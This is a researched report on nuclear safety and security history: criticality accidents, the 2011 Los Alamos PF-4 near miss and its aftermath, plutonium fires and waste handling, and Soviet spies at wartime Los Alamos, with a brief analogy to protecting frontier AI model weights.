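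As a safety check, experimenters measure neutron multiplication as they add metal and plot its reciprocal, which falls toward zero as the assembly nears criticality. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes an April 1952 accident at Los Alamos in which the team did not draw this graph, though the rules required it. Two people had independently made the same error in calculating how many uranium plates the team could stack, and the graph would have shown plainly that eleven were too many. The team was working by remote control, so the burst of radiation hurt no one.

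Such a burst usually stops itself quickly, without a nuclear explosion, because heat expands the metal or bubbles spread the liquid out. A solution can then cool, settle and start reacting again. The burst releases neutrons and gamma rays that can kill people standing within a few meters.

Because nobody can react in time, engineers try to keep every operation well short of criticality. Their main principle is the double contingency rule, which requires that at least two unlikely, independent things go wrong at the same time before an accident is possible. For example, a worker might load a double batch just as a water pipe bursts. The failures must be independent because, if a single mistake can remove both protections, the operation effectively has only one.

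### The accident record

The first two deaths, both at Los Alamos, involved the same 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. On August 21, 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around it by hand. The neutron counters showed that the last brick would take the assembly past critical. As Daghlian pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. He received about 510 rem, a dose that is often fatal even with treatment, and died 28 days later.

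Nine months later, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment to colleagues, lowering a beryllium shell over the sphere with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

Los Alamos later ran such experiments by remote control from a quarter of a mile away. It had eight more accidental bursts in experiments and research reactors by 1962. Experimenters were still making mistakes, but the distance protected them, and none of the bursts killed anyone.

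Workers who dissolved and purified the metal in the processing plants did not have distance to protect them. At Y-12 in June 1958, enriched uranium solution leaked through a valve into pipes that staff were testing with water. The pipes were narrow enough to prevent a chain reaction, but the 55-gallon drum that staff drained them into was wide enough to allow one. An operator saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped away and then saw a blue flash. Eight people received significant doses, the highest 461 rem, and McLaughlin and colleagues think the alarm and a quick evacuation saved at least one of them. A supervisor on the previous shift had noticed the leak but not logged it, and accounts conflict on whether he told his replacement.

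Six months later Cecil Kelley, a chemical operator at Los Alamos, switched on a stirrer in a tank that normally held only traces of plutonium. During a year-end inventory, plutonium-rich solids had washed into the system, and more than three kilograms of plutonium had collected in a layer floating on top. The layer was 203 millimeters thick and would have been critical at 210. The stirrer pushed liquid up the walls, which thickened the layer at the center and set off a burst of radiation within about a second. Kelley died 36 hours later. The laboratory's criticality committee had reviewed the area a month earlier. It knew the shape of the large tanks made criticality more likely and planned to replace them, but judged the existing rules good enough for another six to eight months.

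McLaughlin and colleagues list 60 criticality accidents up to 1999, which killed 21 people. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, 26 of them in the United States. The other 22 happened in processing plants and are the better guide to everyday work. The table sorts these 22 by who ran the plant.

| Country | Process accidents | State-owned or state-controlled plants | Commercial plants | Deaths |
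|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 2 | 9 |

State plants had 20 of the 22 accidents, but they also did most of the work. The counts can't be converted to rates without figures for how much material each kind of plant handled. The two commercial accidents killed three people, and the 20 state accidents killed six. In 1964 an operator at a private plant in Rhode Island mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for a weak one and poured it into a mixing tank. The plant's license did not cover that use of the tank, and no regulator had visited in the 131 days since the plant opened.

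The Japanese accident occurred at Tokaimura in 1999, when technicians combined too much enriched uranium. Two of them died, and the authorities told 310,000 people nearby to take shelter. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), part of a newsroom investigation of the weapons complex, the American analyst Sixto Almodovar cited Japanese press reports that company officials had admitted encouraging shortcuts to raise output. This suggests that the profit motive weakened safety, but state plants had their own reasons to hurry. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments put production first.

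The strongest evidence for state custody is that the people running the state's plants learned to make them safer. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year. Since the mid-1960s the rate has been about one every ten years. Plants replaced large tanks with narrow ones, hired criticality specialists and worked from written standards, which criticality experimenters had begun to draft on their own initiative.

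The last American process criticality accident happened on October 17, 1978, at a government plant in Idaho that recovered uranium from used reactor fuel. A water valve had leaked for a month and diluted a chemical that kept the uranium from building up. A recorder that would have shown the leak had run out of paper weeks earlier, an alarm marked on the plant's drawings did not exist, and operators were using an outdated procedure. Shielding protected the staff. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists 1978 as the year of the last American criticality accident. The last one at a weapons laboratory happened at Livermore in March 1963.

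### The photograph of August 2011

That long run without an accident does not show how much margin was left on any given day. The most detailed case for judging that margin is a near miss in PF-4, the building where Los Alamos casts and tests plutonium parts. The main source is the official occurrence report, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Management Concern* (2011).

On August 4, 2011, technicians cast eight plutonium rods and moved them into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The rods sat in cans that limited how many neutrons passed between them. Four rods were in each of two locations, which had separate mass limits. A loose metal bar wrapped in yellow and black tape marked the boundary between the locations.

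A researcher wanted photographs of the rods. The project's lead engineer, who was authorized to work in that glovebox, planned to hold up each rod for the photographer. The rods were to stay there for a month or more, so there was no hurry. But on August 11 the photographer became free while the engineer was at a late lunch, and the researcher started without her. He was not authorized to work in that glovebox, and he saw the posted limits but did not read them.

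He took the rods out of their cans and laid them on the glovebox floor, which broke the first control. He then moved four of them across to the other four, which put too much plutonium in one location. Finally, he used the boundary bar to prop up some of the rods. The three controls were nominally separate, but one person who had not read a sign defeated them all in a few minutes. After that, safety depended on how much plutonium was already in the glovebox and on nobody bringing more.

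The engineer came in at about 2:15 p.m. and was the first person in the room to recognize the problem. The rules required workers to stop, stand at least 15 feet away, call for help and leave the material alone until a criticality specialist had assessed it. Instead, the engineer suggested that the researcher put everything back, and he did so while the photographer, who had finished taking pictures, packed up. Her supervisor said a casting job elsewhere in the room should continue. A technician stayed at a computer near the glovebox, unaware that anything was wrong, until managers arrived 20 to 30 minutes later.

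The criticality specialists got the call at about 2:35. They walked ten minutes to a parking garage, searched its three floors for their vehicle, drove five miles and reached the room at about 3:15.

The rule against touching the material exists because people instinctively try to separate the pieces, which can make things worse. Hands are mostly water, which reflects neutrons and slows them down. Intervening made two earlier accidents worse. At the Rhode Island plant, a manager went back in after the first burst and turned off the stirrer. The liquid changed shape and set off a second burst, which exposed him and a colleague. In 1968 a shift supervisor at Mayak, the main Soviet plutonium plant, tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back to a vessel that had already gone critical twice, and caused a third burst. He died about a month later.

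Investigators at Los Alamos put much of the blame on training. Each group had certified its own workers, and the quarterly check could consist of watching someone move material once. The researcher usually handled tiny quantities in gloveboxes that had a single limit, and he had never seen a boundary bar. He had also seen all the plutonium together when it was cast a week earlier, so he assumed it was safe to put the rods together again. Managers had announced in March that every glovebox would have an owner who had to approve work in it. They had promised further instructions, but the investigators could not find any.

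The first outside account, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011*, was by the Safety Board's two resident inspectors, Broderick and Davis (2011), who reported both the excess plutonium and the improper response. Management stopped work in PF-4 for a briefing and made every worker complete training before returning. By winter the laboratory had a new certification process with an exam, a practical demonstration and an oral board. In *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011*, Broderick and Davis (2011) judged it more credible than both the old process and what the rest of the laboratory typically used.

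### How close it came

The Center for Public Integrity brought the episode to wide attention in June 2017. Its reporters wrote that the technicians had "nearly caused a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and that a few more rods would have set one off. The reporters put the amount of material at roughly 25 percent over the posted limit. Doug Bowen, the laboratory's top criticality expert in 2011, told them the workers "got lucky" because they could easily have brought in more material for the picture. A few days after the episode, a senior safety official at Los Alamos had called it the most severe event in years.

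Frank Klotz, then the head of NNSA, responded in a statement, which the Los Alamos Daily Post printed in full in *Klotz Responds To Center For Public Integrity’s Series On Safety Culture*. He said the article attacked the laboratory's safety culture without the full context. He correctly noted that no DOE nuclear facility had suffered a criticality accident in nearly 40 years, but he did not address how close the rods had come to causing one.

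The Center's stronger claim is hard to check because neither the laboratory nor the Safety Board published the mass of the rods or an estimate of k. Engineers set mass limits low enough that the material should stay subcritical even after a mishap such as a flood, so a pile 25 percent over its limit may still be far from critical. Whether a few more rods would have made the pile critical depends on its k before they were added, as the formula shows. Bowen's argument is more secure because it rests on the controls having failed, not on a value of k. Los Alamos gave the event a mild classification, significance category 3 on a scale where lower numbers are more serious.

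### The engineers leave and PF-4 stops

The most important consequence of the near miss was the departure of staff who were supposed to prevent another. Bowen told the Center that 12 of the 14 criticality staff left within a year to eighteen months. He blamed managers who saw little need for them, including an official from one of the firms in the operating consortium. By Bowen's account, the official said repeatedly that the laboratory could do without a criticality program. The official did not respond to the reporters. A group of DOE's own experts independently supported the general picture, writing in April 2012 that the staff had lost trust in their managers. The Center also blamed the production bonuses the contractor could earn.

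In 2005 NNSA found that the criticality safety program at Los Alamos relied on its experts' knowledge and lacked the written analyses that the rules required. When the Safety Board complained the following year, a laboratory director replied that Los Alamos "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible". In 2007 the laboratory found that the amount of material it allowed in some PF-4 vault rooms could lead to a critical arrangement. It closed the building for a month and began reviewing its limits, but it never finished the improvement plan it had drawn up in 2006.

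Peter Winokur, the Safety Board's chairman, reported the results to the Secretary of Energy in a July 2013 letter (Winokur, 2013). Los Alamos had calculated that it needed 17 criticality analysts, but it had two full-time and two part-time, plus three part-time subcontractors. Of 419 operations with plutonium and similar materials in PF-4, 110 had no up-to-date criticality evaluation. Some existing evaluations left out obvious hazards. One omitted a possible leak from a cooling-water system, and another assumed that nothing would slow neutrons down, although workers there used polyethylene packaging, which slows them very well.

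Operators mostly worked from posted signs without using written procedures, the practice that had failed in 2011. Criticality rules had been violated 15 times in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012. Federal overseers or the Safety Board's staff had found six of these violations. The Board's staff suspected that the effect of the 2011 retraining was already wearing off. During their visit, they saw a container of plutonium or similar material in a part of a glovebox where none was allowed. Several workers and production managers argued that this should not count as a violation because the glovebox contained no liquids at the time.

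The building had already stopped work by the time Winokur wrote. *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (Center for Public Integrity, 2017) gives an account of the shutdown from Neile Miller, then the acting head of NNSA. Four federal experts warned her that Los Alamos lacked the people to prevent an accident. She telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. McMillan was reluctant at first because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working, but he agreed during the call. The pause began on June 27, 2013.

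McMillan told employees to expect a pause of less than a year. By Klotz's account, it lasted about three and a half years, until late 2016. But for *LANL defends plutonium facility after critical report*, DeRoma (2017) obtained a June 2017 memo in which the laboratory's operations chief called PF-4 "96-percent operational", with one plutonium-purifying process still to restart. That would put the full restart more than four years after the pause began. An internal estimate put the cost of an idle PF-4 at up to $1.36 million a day. The pause also prevented 29 planned tests of plutonium pits, the cores of US warheads, because no other site could do them.

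To the government's credit, a federal official was willing to stop irreplaceable weapons work because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the state, as owner, always puts the mission first. But she acted eight years after NNSA first found the program deficient and almost two years after the photograph, when hardly any qualified engineers were left. Restarting the work took so long partly because a criticality engineer needs about a year and a half of training to qualify. In February 2017 the Safety Board counted ten fully qualified engineers at Los Alamos, where the work called for 27.

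### The violation of August 2017

Two months after Klotz defended the laboratory, a PF-4 crew cast a plutonium shell, part of a pit. It was the first cast there in about four years (Albuquerque Journal, 2017). The crew then moved the shell to a place that already held plutonium metal, although the limit allowed metal or shells but not both. Plaue (2017), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 1, 2017*, told the Safety Board that the crew had not used a checklist required for every move. Workers discovered the mistake three days later, when they moved the shell again, but did not follow the procedure for reporting it.

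This crew should have been among the best prepared in the building. It had just passed a federal readiness review, and the Santa Fe New Mexican (2017) reported that it was one of the few crews that had lost no members since. *'Criticality safety event' occurred at LANL's plutonium facility* (Oswald, 2017) reports that Los Alamos paused operations and disqualified workers.

The laboratory said that it set "extremely aggressive limits" to rule out an accident (HeraldNet, *Oversight panel*). NNSA officials went further and said that there had been no risk of a criticality at any time (O'Neill, *NNSA*, Los Alamos Daily Post). They may well be right, since one misplaced shell was a smaller departure from the rules than the photograph had been. Even so, it is troubling that the mistakes were so alike. The laboratory attributed the misplaced shell to unclear responsibilities, poor communication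 and ambiguous documents (Plaue 2017, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending October 27, 2017*). Its investigators had found much the same faults in 2011, before the retraining, the new certification and the shutdown.

Outside checking therefore still matters at PF-4. But NNSA's Los Alamos field office, which found five of the 15 violations in early 2013, was about 75 percent staffed in May 2026, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). Managers expected to lose several more people within months, many of them involved in safety oversight. The office had estimated its staffing needs before work at the site sped up, and the inspectors expected the pace to keep rising.

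## Plutonium contamination, fires and waste

Leaks and fires are much more common in plutonium buildings than accidental chain reactions. Most of these leaks and fires hurt nobody, but because they happen so often, they show more about everyday habits, including who notices a broken safeguard and how long the public waits to hear about it.

### Why workers handle plutonium in gloveboxes

Plutonium-239 gives off alpha particles, which travel only a few centimeters in air and cannot get through the outer layer of skin. It is dangerous mainly when inhaled as dust. Particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across lodge deep in the lungs, and over the years some of the plutonium moves to the liver and bones. It stays there for decades, irradiating nearby cells and raising the risk of cancer, so specialists add up the dose over the 50 years after inhalation. The federal limit for a radiation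 worker is 5 rem a year, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.

Plutonium metal can also burn because it gives off heat as it reacts with oxygen. A solid lump loses this heat before it builds up, but chips and dust have so much surface for their weight that they can ignite by themselves in ordinary air. Burning turns the metal into an oxide powder, some of it fine enough to inhale, and the hot smoke carries the powder away.

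Gloveboxes guard against both dangers. Fans keep the air pressure inside the box lower than in the room, so a small hole draws air in instead of letting dust out. The air leaves through filters, and monitors in the room sound an alarm if radioactive dust gets past the box. Operators fill some boxes with a gas such as argon, in which plutonium cannot burn. The weak points are gloves that tear, window seals that age, and anything in the box that can feed a fire.

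### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium pits from 1952 to 1989. On the night of September 11, 1957, scrap plutonium ignited in a glovebox there and set fire to its plastic windows. Staff turned up the fans to clear the smoke, which drew the flames into the exhaust filters. The filters were also combustible, and once they burned through, smoke carrying plutonium went up the stack. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plant, told newspapers about the fire but did not report any significant contamination.

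A smaller fire in 1965 left 25 workers with up to 17 times the permitted amount of plutonium in their lungs. On May 11, 1969, scrap ignited again in another building. The operating contractor, Dow Chemical, had fitted the gloveboxes there with plastic and a wood-based board to shield workers from radiation, and this shielding fed the fire. The area had no sprinklers, partly because water can set off a chain reaction. Firefighters put the fire out with water anyway, and no chain reaction occurred. This time most of the filters held, but the cleanup took about two years.

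The plant's second big fire, in 1969, led to the disclosure of plutonium released in the first, in 1957. Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, doubted the official assurances and sampled the soil around the plant with a colleague. They found plutonium well outside the fence. In 1970 the commission answered that most of it had not come from the 1969 fire. Thousands of drums of plutonium-contaminated oil had leaked outdoors for years into soil that the wind then blew away, and some plutonium had escaped in the 1957 fire. The plant's neighbors learned of that release more than twelve years later, because outsiders had taken measurements. Later studies for the state of Colorado judged the added cancer risk to neighbors to be low, but nobody had established that when the commission gave its assurances.

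On June 6, 1989, acting on tips from inside the plant, more than 70 federal agents raided Rocky Flats to look for environmental crimes. DOE, which by then owned the plant, had conceded in a 1986 internal memo that some of its waste handling was plainly illegal, and the FBI quoted the memo in its application for a search warrant. In 1992 Rockwell International, which had replaced Dow as operating contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Members of the grand jury had also wanted to charge individuals, including DOE officials, but the prosecutors refused.

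The raid is stronger evidence against state custody than the fires are. The fires happened when engineers still had much to learn about how plutonium burns. By 1986 the plant's federal owner had the facts in writing, but it took another federal agency, with the power to search and prosecute, to act on them three years later. Rocky Flats never made pits again, and the work eventually went to PF-4 at Los Alamos.

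### The WIPP release and other shipping mistakes

Los Alamos kept its own drums outdoors in tents. They held waste from decades of weapons work, such as gloves, tools and lab coats contaminated with plutonium. In 2011 a wildfire came within miles of them. DOE then promised New Mexico that it would move most of this waste by June 30, 2014 to WIPP, its repository in a salt bed half a mile underground in the south of the state.

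Some of the drums contained nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so packers had to mix the salts with an absorbent that could not burn, such as mineral cat litter. When Los Alamos rewrote the packing procedure in 2012, the new version specified an "organic" absorbent instead of an "inorganic" one. Reviewers did not correct the word, and the packers followed the procedure and bought a litter made of wheat, which can burn. DOE's accident investigation board later found that workers had complained of foaming and smoke during packing, and that supervisors had told them to wait until it stopped.

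Drum 68660 went to WIPP in January 2014. The litter and nitrates inside reacted slowly, giving off heat that sped up the reaction, and gas built up. On the night of February 14, about ten weeks after packing, the lid gave way and hot material sprayed into the storage room.

Nobody was underground when an air monitor raised the alarm. The ventilation system switched to its filters, but leaking dampers let some air bypass them, and a little contamination reached the surface. Managers took about ten hours to order the staff to shelter indoors. Tests found traces of radioactive material in just over twenty workers, and DOE estimated that the highest dose was below 0.01 rem, less than an average American receives in a week. A monitoring center run by New Mexico State University soon detected plutonium and americium in the air outside the site, in amounts too small to endanger anyone.

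WIPP accepted no shipments for more than three years, until April 2017, which left sites around the country with nowhere to send their waste. DOE first estimated that recovery would cost about $240 million, not counting a new ventilation system. In 2016 the Los Angeles Times put the long-term cost at more than $2 billion.

DOE handled disclosure much better than the commission had at Rocky Flats. It announced the alarm the next day, and its investigation board published a first report within ten weeks. The second report, in April 2015, traced the accident to the packing procedure and blamed the laboratory's contractor and the federal offices that oversaw it. Neither the contractor nor the offices had caught the mistake before the drum burst, although the packers had seen its effects.

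In June 2017, two months after WIPP began to accept shipments again, Los Alamos sent small quantities of plutonium or similar material to Livermore and Savannah River by commercial air cargo. Staff had packed it for road transport, and federal rules bar such packages from aircraft because changes in air pressure can damage them. The check on shipping papers had failed. The laboratory reported the error to NNSA, which made it public within about a week. The packages arrived intact and nobody was harmed. That summer, the Center for Public Integrity reviewed government records and counted at least 25 cases in five years in which weapons contractors had wrongly packed or shipped dangerous materials.

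### The drums still at Los Alamos

About 2,600 drums of radioactive waste remain at Los Alamos, twelve years after the deadline DOE had promised to meet. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous-waste permit, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). The state also issued an "imminent and substantial endangerment" order, which James Kenney, its environment secretary, called one of the most serious steps his department can take. His main worry is another wildfire. The order requires a full inventory and the removal of the waste by the end of 2031, with possible fines of $5,000 a day.

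New Mexico argues that DOE has put other states' waste first. From 2023 to 2025, DOE sent WIPP 992 containers of waste from its Idaho laboratory and 198 from Los Alamos, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *NMED issues draft Waste Isolation Pilot Plant permit* (2026). The state says this breaks a 2023 settlement in which DOE agreed to prioritize the waste at Los Alamos. Since 1995, Idaho has had an agreement with court-enforceable deadlines, which probably explains part of the gap.

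The December order came after most of a year of escalation. In February the state announced its first enforcement steps in *NMED acts to hold DOE accountable for legacy waste* (New Mexico Environment Department, 2026). One concerned a site where Los Alamos had buried waste. DOE and its cleanup contractor contested that step in March and asked for a hearing, according to Department of Energy notices. In April the state proposed new terms for WIPP. Waste from Los Alamos would have to make up 55 percent of the volume that WIPP buries from 2027 to 2031 and 75 percent after that, and the waste stored above ground would have to be removed by July 2028. According to Nuclear News' *New Mexico comes after DOE again on WIPP waste*, a group representing towns near DOE's cleanup sites objected that such terms would slow cleanup in New Mexico and elsewhere.

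DOE did not immediately comment on the December order. Federal officials have previously said that the drums have protections, and a contractor reported a record 89 shipments in the fiscal year that ended in September, more than double the previous year's number. WIPP will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit and holds hearings. Nobody has reported an injury from the stored drums, but the state has been pointing out the risk they pose since a wildfire in 2000, and DOE has known how to remove that risk throughout that time.

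### Leaking gloveboxes at PF-4

Gloveboxes at PF-4 have continued to leak since Triad took over the laboratory in 2018. The most serious leak was in June 2020, when a glove failed while a worker was handling plutonium-238. This form of plutonium powers spacecraft batteries and is about 275 times as radioactive per gram as the plutonium in weapons. The worker's skin, hair and clothing were contaminated, and nasal swabs suggested that the worker had inhaled some of the plutonium. The laboratory also tested fourteen colleagues.

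Most leaks do far less harm. At least five gloveboxes leaked between late March and mid-April 2023, but no workers had skin contamination, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos plutonium-handling gloveboxes breached several times in March, April* (2023). A worker did have skin contamination after a glovebox failure in spring 2024, but the laboratory said there were no significant health effects, according to Salem's *Los Alamos confirms DNFSB staff report on glove boxes not safety concern* (2024).

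Some of the leaks came from equipment meant as an improvement. In August 2025 the laboratory's own safety staff found contamination seeping from one of the new seals around the glovebox windows. They checked the others and found several more in poor condition, though no more contamination had escaped, according to the *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 29, 2025* (2025), written by resident inspectors from the Safety Board (DNFSB). A good safety culture should lead staff to find faults and check for others like them, as they did here.

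That December a container of plutonium-238 suddenly lost pressure while workers were cutting it open in a glovebox. In February 2026 workers removing an old cutting tool found fragments that the event had forced under it. They stopped, reported the find and put the fragments in a sturdy container, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026). They acted correctly, but the fragments had gone unnoticed for about two months.

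### Four fires since 2023

The inspectors see a worse pattern in the fires. On January 9, 2023, a sanding disk coated with plutonium dust caught fire by itself as a worker passed it from one glovebox to another. The small flame went out on its own. *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending January 13, 2023* (Boussouf and Gutowski, 2023) reported that managers paused all grinding, cutting and polishing, but that nobody had told the fire department.

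The fire on November 6 that year was bigger. Workers were crushing material that had been in storage since 1983, and when they started the crusher, they saw a flash, then flames and smoke. Every air monitor in the room and one next door went off. The likely cause was calcium metal in the old material (Gutowski 2023, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending November 10, 2023*). Everyone got out uninjured and without any sign of having inhaled plutonium. The room stayed closed for at least ten days (Parsons 2023, *Glovebox Fire shuts portion of LANL plutonium lab for nearly two weeks*).

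On March 20, 2025, a saw blade caught fire. Managers had approved ethanol, which is flammable, to cool the blade because other coolants would have contaminated the samples. The amount was within the limit in a general fire evaluation, but nobody had finished an evaluation of this job. The workers and emergency staff responded well, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending March 28, 2025* (2025). An inspector who happened to be in the building saw the response.

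The fourth fire broke out on June 15, 2026. Workers were testing how to burn off a resin that the laboratory uses to recover americium, a radioactive metal that builds up in aging plutonium. They put clean resin in a furnace inside a glovebox, set the temperature and left, as their permit allowed. When they came back, they smelled something odd and then saw flames. They shut down the furnace and raised the alarm, and the fire burned itself out. Nobody was hurt, no contamination spread, and the glovebox contained only residue from earlier work. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's inspectors, the furnace settings should have kept the resin well below the temperature at which it ignites, and the cause was still unknown that week.

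A week later, inspectors at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board considered the four fires together and called all of them preventable. DOE's standards call for automatic fire suppression in gloveboxes, but most in PF-4 lack it. Around 2017, the laboratory's managers approved a substitute: specialists would write a detailed fire evaluation for each kind of work, and the design and use of the glovebox would follow its recommendations. In three of the four cases, the work had changed and nobody had redone the evaluation.

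The laboratory had a reason to look for a substitute. If a fire damages a glovebox and the sprinklers in the room go off, water could reach the plutonium and make a chain reaction more likely. Many gloveboxes have no criticality evaluation that allows for flooding, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos glovebox fire sprinklers could cause criticality, safety watchdog says* (2024). Written evaluations can protect people as well as hardware does, but unlike sprinklers, they work only if someone updates them each time the work changes.

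NNSA's understaffed field office had noticed that the evaluations were weak. In March 2026, three months before the furnace fire, it rejected a recent one for not identifying the hazards adequately, according to DNFSB (2026). The same week, the laboratory's managers acknowledged that they were again getting worse at keeping combustible material out of the plutonium areas. Both the field office and the managers therefore knew of the general problem before the fire, but neither stopped this job.

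The inspectors wrote up the June fire within four days, and ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos investigating furnace glovebox fire inside plutonium facility* (2026) had reported it by July 5. Almost everything the public knows about the four fires comes from the inspectors' weekly reports. By the end of July, the Board had said it was pausing publication of its technical documents, including those reports, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026). The Board was also in a dispute with DOE over access to information. News of a future fire may therefore take longer to come out.

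### What a large release could do

None of these fires released plutonium outside the building. In July 2026 researchers concluded that a serious accident at Los Alamos could kill more people than the federal government has estimated, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). Such estimates differ widely because they rest on a chain of factors that multiply:

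release = plutonium involved × fraction damaged × fraction that becomes airborne × fraction fine enough to inhale × fraction that escapes the building

Suppose a fire burns 1,000 grams of plutonium metal. If 0.05 percent becomes airborne, half of that is fine enough to inhale and a tenth of the inhalable part gets out of the building, the release is 0.025 grams. If the doors are open and all of the inhalable part gets out, it is 0.25 grams. Analysts then estimate where the wind takes the plutonium and add up the doses of everyone downwind. DOE's rule of thumb is 0.0006 cancer deaths for each rem a person receives, so 100,000 people with 0.1 rem each would mean about six deaths over the following decades. A tenfold change in any one of these factors changes the estimated deaths tenfold.

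A large disagreement is unsurprising, given how much past estimates for PF-4 have varied. In 2009 the Safety Board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose a person at the edge of the site to more than 100 times DOE's guideline of 25 rem. The laboratory removed combustible material and strengthened the building, then calculated a dose of 23 rem, just under the guideline. In 2012 the Board answered that some of the new assumptions were too favorable and that the true figure could exceed 100 rem.

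NNSA has since accepted a smaller safety margin for some work. In 2025 PF-4 began processing plutonium-238 from Idaho under temporarily higher limits. NNSA's headquarters had to approve this because, even with safeguards working, an accident could give a member of the public more than the guideline dose, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending May 23, 2025* (2025). Triad has drafted a new safety analysis for the whole building, the first to follow DOE's 2014 standard rather than its 1994 one. The draft gives the building's fire suppression system safety functions that the current analysis does not rely on (DNFSB 2025).

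## Espionage, lost secrets and break-ins

At least four Soviet spies worked at wartime Los Alamos, even though the Army could vet, watch and prosecute people, powers that should make a government better than a company at keeping secrets.

### The wartime spies

The four had very different jobs, so they had very different things to give away.

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | What he passed on | When investigators identified him | What happened to him |
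|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist on the British team | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb | 1949 | Served nine years in a British prison |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | An early account of the same bomb | About 1950 | Never faced charges |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | A hand-drawn sketch and notes | 1950 | Served almost ten years |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | Unknown, probably details of the firing circuit | 1955 | Had already fled to the Soviet bloc |

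The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives around the core went off at the same moment and squeezed it until it became supercritical. Fuchs helped work out the theory, and Carr and McGehee, two historians at Los Alamos, conclude in *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) that he knew as much about the weapon as anyone. Hall was 19, but his information reached the Soviets before Fuchs's did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Greenglass, whose sketch Pruitt describes in an article for History.com, made parts for the project and knew little physics.

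Seborer came to public notice only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes published *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, based on a few dozen pages of old FBI files. In 1955 a lawyer with Soviet contacts had told an FBI informant that Seborer gave the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". That was probably an exaggeration, because Seborer worked on the circuits that set off the detonators, and Carr and McGehee think he had only a limited view of the rest of the bomb.

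Vetting missed Fuchs because each government relied on someone else's judgment. He had been a Communist student in Germany before he fled the Nazis. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, reports that British officials cleared him in 1941. They had heard about his politics, partly from a German consulate, but discounted the consulate's report because it came from Nazis. When Fuchs went to the United States in 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted a British assurance that the whole team had clearance. In 1947 a British office in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for another visit, and the commission agreed in about two weeks. Hall was hard to vet for a different reason: he was 18 when the project hired him and had hardly any past to investigate.

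The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that surveillance also failed at Los Alamos, where security officers listened to telephone calls and read letters but did not catch a single spy. The spies did their normal jobs well. Fuchs later told his interrogator that he had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind. He and Greenglass passed their material to Harry Gold, a courier so nondescript that nobody noticed him. Hall used a different courier.

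Groves also told people only what they needed for their own work, to limit the damage any one person could do. He relaxed this rule at Los Alamos after the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him that physicists could not solve the implosion problem without talking to each other. Scientists there discussed the whole project at a weekly meeting. The restrictions probably limited what Seborer could hand over, but they could not limit what Fuchs handed over, because his job was to understand the whole bomb.

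In 1949 the commander of a Navy laboratory in Connecticut wanted to remove Seborer as a security risk because of his Communist associations. A review board asked for more investigation, and the laboratory decided to keep him. He then moved to another Navy job, where he helped plan the secret locations of electronic equipment in harbors. He resigned in 1951 and soon left the country, without anyone in the government knowing he had been a spy.

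At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of Fuchs would be a senior researcher who needs access to a whole model. Background checks could easily miss such a person. Fuchs could carry a bomb design in his head, but nobody can memorize the billions or trillions of numbers in a frontier model. A thief has to copy a very large file, which either a government or a company can block or watch for. Training methods are more like bomb designs because a researcher can remember the important ideas and write them down at home. Protecting them therefore depends much more on trusting the right people.

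### What the stolen designs were worth

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than American experts had expected. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a 1946 estimate put the test at about 1951, and in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Spying may explain part of the difference, since the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that, by some estimates, it had saved the Soviet program about two years.

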